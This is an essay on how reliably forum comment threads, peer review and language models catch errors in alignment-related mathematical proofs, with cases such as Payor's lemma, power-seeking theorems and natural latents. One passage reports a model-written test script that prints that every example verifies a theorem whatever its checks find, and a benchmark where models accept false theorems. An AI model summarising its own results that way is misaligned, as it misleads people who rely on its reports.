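Yudhister Kumar tried to fill this gap in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), which he wrote after a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, with Demski as his mentor. Kumar argued that Demski's rules hold in a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano developed in 2012 and that was already known to be consistent. If the probability of x is strictly between a and b, Christiano's logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is.

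Kumar assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the system can prove it. Demski replied in the comments that this is false, and gave the counterexample L, "the probability of L is less than 1". If L had probability 0.8, the system would assign probability 1 to the claim that L's probability is below 0.9. That claim implies L, so L would also have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other probability below 1, so L must have probability 1. That makes L false, so a sound system can't prove it.

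The mistake affects the first rule. Kumar showed that if x is provable, the system is certain that p(x) > c. He then concluded that the system could prove p(x) > c, which doesn't follow.

A weaker lemma holds in Christiano's logic if "certain" replaces "provable" throughout. Suppose the system is certain that B(B(x) → x) implies x. If the probability of B(x) → x is above c, the system is certain that it believes B(x) → x, and so is certain of x. If the probability is below c, the probability of x is also below c, because x implies B(x) → x. The system is then certain that it doesn't believe x, which makes B(x) → x certain and contradicts the assumption that its probability is below c. This leaves only the borderline case of a probability of exactly c, which Christiano's principle doesn't settle. Kumar's proof skipped a similar borderline case.

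But assigning probability 1 to cooperation doesn't prove that the agents will actually cooperate, since L has probability 1 and is false. Demski made a similar point about another commenter's variant, in which the system proves only that cooperation is probable. Such a proof shows only that the agents will cooperate if their probability estimates are any good.

On 24 October 2024 Kumar added a note to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, calling its framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally. The note doesn't mention the false assumption, and the summary still states that the lemma holds in Christiano's logic. A year later Demski still didn't know how to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure for uncertain agents. LessWrong's topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes the benefits a probabilistic version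 would have "if it works out".

### What the request for checking produced

Demski wrote "too good to be true? Please check my math." above the 2023 proof. He mentioned no reward, whereas the natural latents bounty offered $500. The post received seven comments, three of them Demski's own replies.

One reader noticed that the last line of the proof cited lines 4 and 1 instead of 5 and 3. Another found a missing negation sign, apparently in the axiom that gives disproved statements a probability of zero. A third asked whether two inferences used only the axioms in the setup. Demski said he had used others and would clarify, and a footnote now explains that the passage assumes ordinary probabilistic reasoning. The remaining comment corrected his description of Payor's lemma, which needs fewer assumptions than Löb's theorem.

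At least one reader must therefore have followed the proof to its last line, but nobody reported verifying all of it. The proof has only six lines, so reading it carefully comes close to checking it in full. Demski himself had raised the harder question of whether the axioms were consistent, and nobody in the thread answered it.

Readers of Kumar's post also caught two notation errors, and he thanked them. One was an "or" in place of an "and" in the basic law of probability. As written, the law implies that every sentence has probability zero, including tautologies, which the next line assigns probability 1. The other was an inequality pointing the wrong way. Kumar said he had fixed the inequality, but both errors were still in a later copy of the post.

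The revised Dutch book argument included no request for checking, but it got more searching criticism than the lemma. A bug had kept the post off LessWrong's front page when Demski published it in June 2020, and the site reposted it in October. Readers then found an unfinished note that Demski had written to himself in the text, and a passage that used "CDT" in two senses. Mennen challenged the assumption that the whole argument depended on. Readers could question that assumption by asking what an agent would do in a particular case, without checking any algebra. By contrast, finding the fault in Kumar's post required knowing Christiano's logic, and Kumar's own mentor found it.

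## How reliably comment threads find mathematical errors

Some of the faults described so far were found within weeks, but one took 46 years. The table gives the detection lag, the time from when a claim was posted to the first public report of its fault, where there is enough evidence to estimate it.

| Claim and date | First public report | Who found the fault, and how | Fault | What survived |
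|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem, 1970 | 2016, after about 46 years | Baez, by trying to reconstruct the argument, then Wentworth in 2021 | Title claims more than the proof | The proof, and stronger versions |
| Dutch book against CDT, January 2019 | Probably within weeks | Diffractor, with an example, first by email | Missing condition | A revised argument |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power, December 2019 | Soon afterwards | Kosoy and Shah, by reading | Overstatement | The theorem behind it |
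| Revised Dutch book, June 2020 | About four months later | Mennen, with an example | Disputed assumption | A weaker criticism of CDT |
| Summaries of the telephone theorem, 2021 | March 2023, after up to two years | Jenner, Lang and Chan, by writing out the proof | Overstatement | The theorem |
| Power-seeking in many environments, 2021 | Within a year | Ofer, in over 40 hours of reading and discussion | Conditions missing from summaries | The theorems |
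| Abstractions lead to exponential families, 2022 | March 2023, after at most 15 months | Wentworth himself, method unknown | Invalid proof | A related theorem |
| Payor's lemma in Christiano's logic, 2023 | Date unclear | Demski, Kumar's mentor, by reading | False assumption | A weaker lemma |
| Resampling theorem, August 2025 | October 2025, after about two months | Gillen and Harwood, in about 20 hours of study and a numerical search | False theorem | A version with another measure of error |
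| Lean proof for many variables, 2026 | In the same thread | Its own author, while answering a question | Proof of the wrong theorem | The proof, for weak latents |

### Who finds the errors

Few of these people were casual readers. Harwood and Gillen wanted to improve the resampling bound, and Jenner and colleagues were writing out proofs to explain Wentworth's research to others. Demski had supervised Kumar's project. Ofer's reason for examining the power-seeking paper isn't clear from the thread, but Ofer spent 40 hours on it, far more than a casual reader would.

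Mennen is the closest to a passing commenter, and the objection to the revised Dutch book needed only an example. Other quick comments have also worked by giving an example. One reader used two strings of bits to rule out the lower bound that Harwood and Gillen were trying to prove, and the reply was "Ah yes, thanks for pointing this out."

Comment threads seem well suited to checking claims that a small example can refute. Long derivations are harder to check because a reader may have to follow every line before finding an error, and most readers have no reason to do that.

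Even an engaged reader may check the wrong part of an argument. One commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was "a bit annoyed" by the section on Pareto optimality and tried to replace it with several simpler constructions. None worked, and the commenter ended up impressed by the proof. All these attempts started from the resampled latent, so they did not test the separate post about resampling, which contained the error.

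Earlier critics of natural abstractions also focused on other questions. Charlie Steiner suggested that there might be too many similar abstractions for the idea to help with alignment, and Steve Byrnes argued that the research didn't address the most important bottlenecks. Jenner and colleagues describe these criticisms as largely separate from their own. Both objections are reasonable, but a reader can raise them without reading a proof.

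In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares wrote that he "had to go digging into the theorems to see what they said". He was disappointed by how little they resembled what he had heard Wentworth imply. Wentworth had warned him that the field was at an early stage and the mathematics merely suggestive, but Soares still felt that Wentworth had oversold his results. A reader can't tell from such general warnings which particular claim goes too far.

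Authors found several faults themselves, sometimes with help from a thread. The person who proved a Lean theorem about weak latents noticed the mistake when a reader asked how the proof measured errors. The question was unrelated to weak and strong latents, but answering it meant rereading the theorem. The comments under *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also show where its 2024 counterexample came from. It reminded one commenter of a counterexample in an earlier post about how much one bit of observation can help an optimiser, and the reply was that the new example had grown out of that one.

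### Numerical searches that gave false reassurance

A numerical search found the most serious error listed in the table, but an earlier search had seemed to support the same theorem. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell included a plot that stayed below their bound. They also compared the new error with the sum of all three original errors, including mediation. The plotted ratio seemed to peak at about 1, apart from an oddity they couldn't explain.

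Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples didn't fit this second pattern either. They reported a ratio above 9.77 for one of them. Someone who reran it got about 3.4 and asked for the code. The results differed only because Gillen and Harwood had divided by the largest of the original errors, while the other person had divided by their sum. Even the lower figure was more than three times what the plot had suggested.

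The plots probably missed these cases because an optimiser that starts with ordinary distributions may never reach such extreme ones.

Searches by both teams had also suggested that the ratio between the best deterministic and stochastic errors has a maximum slightly below 2. A commenter in the 2026 thread has since constructed a larger example, based on 30 points around a circle, with a ratio above 2. A program confirmed this with interval arithmetic and exact fractions, though not in Lean. The earlier searches may have been accurate for small systems, but their results did not hold for larger ones.

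### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

The detection rate is the number of errors found divided by the number that exist, and comment threads show only the first number. If readers have found ten errors in the forum's proofs, the rate could be 90% or 5%, depending on how many they missed.

Comment threads certainly miss some errors that are easy to catch. Nobody seems to have reported the wrong percentage in Turner's counterexample, the false 2022 claim about every optimal regulator or the gap in Harwood's definition. None of these faults is serious, but a patient reader could find each of them with pencil and paper.

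The lags are also misleading, because errors already found in recent proofs can only have short ones. An error in a proof from August 2025 could have a lag of at most 14 months if found by October 2026. Even if half the errors in recent proofs take ten years to find, all the known ones will still have short lags. The good regulator theorem has a long lag partly because the theorem is old.

The importance of a result also affects whether people find errors in its proof. Harwood and Gillen studied the August proof because it claimed a result they wanted to prove themselves. A post that nobody wants to extend gets less scrutiny, so its errors are less likely to appear in a table like the one above.

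The method biologists use to count fish can also estimate the number of hidden errors in a set of proofs. Two people check the same proofs independently. If one finds 6 errors, the other finds 5, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found 8, so about 2 remain. The estimate is usually too low, because both readers tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, but it would still be more informative than a list of known corrections. Comment threads can't provide the data for this estimate, because the second reader can see what the first one wrote, and readers who find nothing rarely say so.

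### What organised reviews have checked

In 2021 three of the forum's users, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, set out to give posts the kind of detailed feedback a referee might give. The posts they reviewed included a research agenda by Demski on how machines could learn norms and an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo on what AI developers could do with vastly more computing power. Neither depends on a proof, so the project provides little evidence about whether organised reviewers would find invalid steps. Shimi's separate study of Turner's work was a closer test, but he read few of the proofs.

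LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users reassess older posts. This gives authors a reason to return to their work, and Turner rewrote his 2019 post for it. The natural abstraction topic page on LessWrong lists three of these reviews for the article by Jenner and colleagues, along with 26 comments and 246 points. But the annual review is mostly about whether a post has proved valuable, which users can judge without checking its mathematics.

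The article by Jenner and colleagues is the best example of organised checking in this field, although nobody commissioned it. They wrote out the proofs of two theorems in full, met Wentworth to check their understanding, and showed him a draft. Through this contact they learned about a failed proof that they might otherwise have spent weeks trying to repair. A reviewer who knew only the posts could not have learned that the proof's author had given up on it.

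Turner's paper went through conference review as well as the forum, and he said that one referee had found real shortcomings. The abstract of the published version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, states that "certain environmental symmetries are sufficient" for the result, a condition that several informal summaries had left out. Some of the credit may belong to Kosoy, Shah and other readers, who had already pushed Turner towards more careful wording.

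### How often readers find errors elsewhere

Researchers in other fields have measured detection rates by planting errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent up to three papers each to 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. After the first paper, some reviewers received training, either in a workshop or from a self-study package.

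Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so training made little difference. They noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Readers who found an average of 2.58 out of nine errors each detected about 29% of them. If readers' chances of finding an error were independent, three readers would all miss a given error 36% of the time, and ten would all miss it only 3% of the time, so a thread with ten careful readers should be fairly reliable at catching errors.

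But readers' chances of finding an error are unlikely to be independent. The same 29% average could come from half the errors being visible to 57% of readers and the other half to nobody, in which case adding readers would not help find the second half. The flaw in the resampling proof looks more like an error of the second kind, because everyone known to have read the faulty step accepted it until a counterexample made Gillen and Harwood look again.

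Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, even though each line either follows or doesn't. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. About 27% judged it valid and 73% invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

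This was a single argument, chosen because it was likely to divide opinion, so 27% isn't an error rate for mathematicians in general. Some of the disagreement was about how much justification a proof needs. The forum has the same difficulty because its authors deliberately write at an intermediate level of rigour. One reader may see a missing inequality as routine while another sees it as a gap, and there is no editor to decide between them.

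Commenters have less to argue about when someone posts a counterexample they can check. Lorell and Wentworth initially questioned Gillen's diagnosis of the August proof, but they could run his code and see that the bound was violated. Turner and Ofer disagreed about which environments mattered and what the prose implied, so no such test could settle their dispute.

### A proof that everyone wanted to check

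The response to Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP is probably the best example of what open checking can do when a proof gets far more attention than those on the Alignment Forum. The P versus NP problem, the best-known open problem in computer science, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In August 2010 Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages, which spread online within two days. Researchers discussed it in hundreds of comments on a blog run by computer scientist Richard Lipton, and others collected the objections on a wiki.

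Commenters took about a week to agree that Deolalikar's proof didn't work. Neil Immerman, who had helped develop the branch of logic that Deolalikar relied on, sent Lipton a letter describing serious errors in how the manuscript used it. Terence Tao and others asked whether the strategy could succeed even if someone repaired the details. Deolalikar wanted to show that a problem called k-SAT is hard, partly from the way its solutions are arranged. The solutions of a related problem, k-XORSAT, can be arranged in much the same way, but k-XORSAT is easy. An argument that relied only on the arrangement would therefore wrongly imply that k-XORSAT is hard too.

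This objection resembles the successful quick comments on the Alignment Forum. The critics found an example that the method couldn't handle and concluded that the 100-page manuscript must contain an error, without having to find the first bad line.

Deolalikar's manuscript was checked under unusual conditions. P versus NP carries a million-dollar prize, thousands of people understand the question, and the creators of the relevant tools were available to comment. Natural latents have perhaps a few dozen serious readers. Finding errors took a week for the 100-page manuscript and two months for the short forum post, which is consistent with attention being the main constraint, though two cases can't establish that. Deolalikar also responded differently from Wentworth and Lorell, saying he had fixed the problems in a revised version, but other researchers didn't accept that he had a proof.

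### Language models as checkers

A language model can read every line of every post, whether or not anyone is interested in it, but for much of 2025 models raised too many false alarms. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and tested whether several models could find the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list, or about 15 false alarms for every real error. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same error again.

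Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had reported, in which case the models were more accurate than they appeared. But an author who received 16 complaints with only one correct would probably stop reading before reaching it.

Results later in the year were much better, although on an easier task. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker that looked for objective mistakes, including errors in formulas and derivations, in papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Human experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor. The confirmation rate doesn't measure how many serious errors the checker missed, which matters most to a reader of an unrefereed proof.

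Models have also tended to accept false theorems presented as true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to make the statements false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. An author who asks a model to help prove a new theorem gives it much the same task.

Even a low false alarm rate can waste a lot of time when most proofs are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 posts contain a fatal error, and a checker flags 80% of the bad proofs and 20% of the good ones. It will flag 8 bad proofs and 18 good ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. If each false alarm takes two hours to dismiss, someone has to spend 36 hours on false alarms to find 8 errors. That might still be worthwhile, since Gillen and Harwood needed more than half that time to find one error.

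A model's mistakes waste much less of people's time if it has to produce a counterexample instead of a criticism, because a short program can check a numerical counterexample in seconds. Claude Opus 5's counterexample to the stronger version of Lorell's theorem was of this kind.

A model's failure to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one. A commenter on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for a counterexample and posted the transcript. The first script tests four distributions, three written by hand and one drawn at random. Whatever the tests find, its last line prints that all the examples verify the theorem. The individual checks do report failures, but someone who read only the last line would miss them.

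The script also ignores any violation smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, to allow for rounding. This is sensible for ordinary distributions, but it would have hidden some counterexamples to the false August theorem. In the alarm example, if the alarms ring one day in a trillion, the new error is about 33 times the old one but still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats, so the script would not have flagged it. The commenter openly said that typing the comment was the longest part of the investigation. Lorell's replacement theorem has a proof, so its validity doesn't depend on this test.

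By 2026, people in the natural latents threads were using models to write and check proofs. The public record is encouraging, but people post a model's successes more readily than its false alarms, and no one has measured how often current models raise false alarms on proofs like these.

### The case for open threads and the case against

Open threads produce responses quickly once someone has found a fault. Lorell had a theorem for a different measure of error about two weeks after Gillen's comment, while a journal might take that long to find a referee.

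Threads also let strangers build on each other's work. Less than two months after Lorell posted his Lean proof, commenters had lowered the constant from 1771 to below 7 in a single rewritten proof that combined several people's contributions. Lean mattered as much as the thread did, because it let each person accept the previous bound without trusting whoever had posted it, a safeguard the August 2025 proof lacked.

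Credit gives people some reason to look for errors. The commenter who ran the search with Claude admitted to noticing the previous "counterexample hubbub" and hoping for some "cheap cred". That is a good motive for running a test, but it is probably too weak to make anyone spend 20 hours on a proof, and credit is harder to get if the proof turns out to be right.

An author can concede a point in a public thread long after the dispute has ended. During the early discussion of power-seeking, a commenter told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner disagreed, but he later returned to the thread to add that the commenter had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error". The original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, now also directs readers to follow-up work that doesn't assume optimal policies. At a journal,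 the commenter might have made this objection in a confidential report.

That exchange can also be evidence against threads. A reader found an important limitation early, but it made no difference for years because the author wasn't persuaded. Unlike a referee, who can hold up publication until the author deals with an objection, a commenter has to rely on the author or somebody else taking it seriously.

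Qualified readers are scarce, and a forum can waste their time because an author can keep revising a theorem while people try to check it. Journal referees get a fixed manuscript. One person worked carefully through the arXiv version of Turner's paper and couldn't find the conditions that his post had mentioned. Turner apologised and explained that the post described a greatly expanded version, which would be online in a few days.

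Votes don't solve this problem. The later post in which Harwood and Gillen described the flaw and their partial results had 58 points, less than half as many as the August 2025 post, and Lorell's replacement theorem had 42. Some of the votes for the August post may have come after the correction, from readers who valued the discussion or the honest note at the top, but many of the congratulations came before it.

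The greatest danger is that other work will depend on an unchecked result. The theorems in the September 2025 paper were unaffected because none of them used the August proof, but Wentworth and Lorell were planning to largely abandon stochastic latents because of that proof. If Harwood and Gillen had chosen a different project that autumn, the next paper might well have relied directly on the false theorem.
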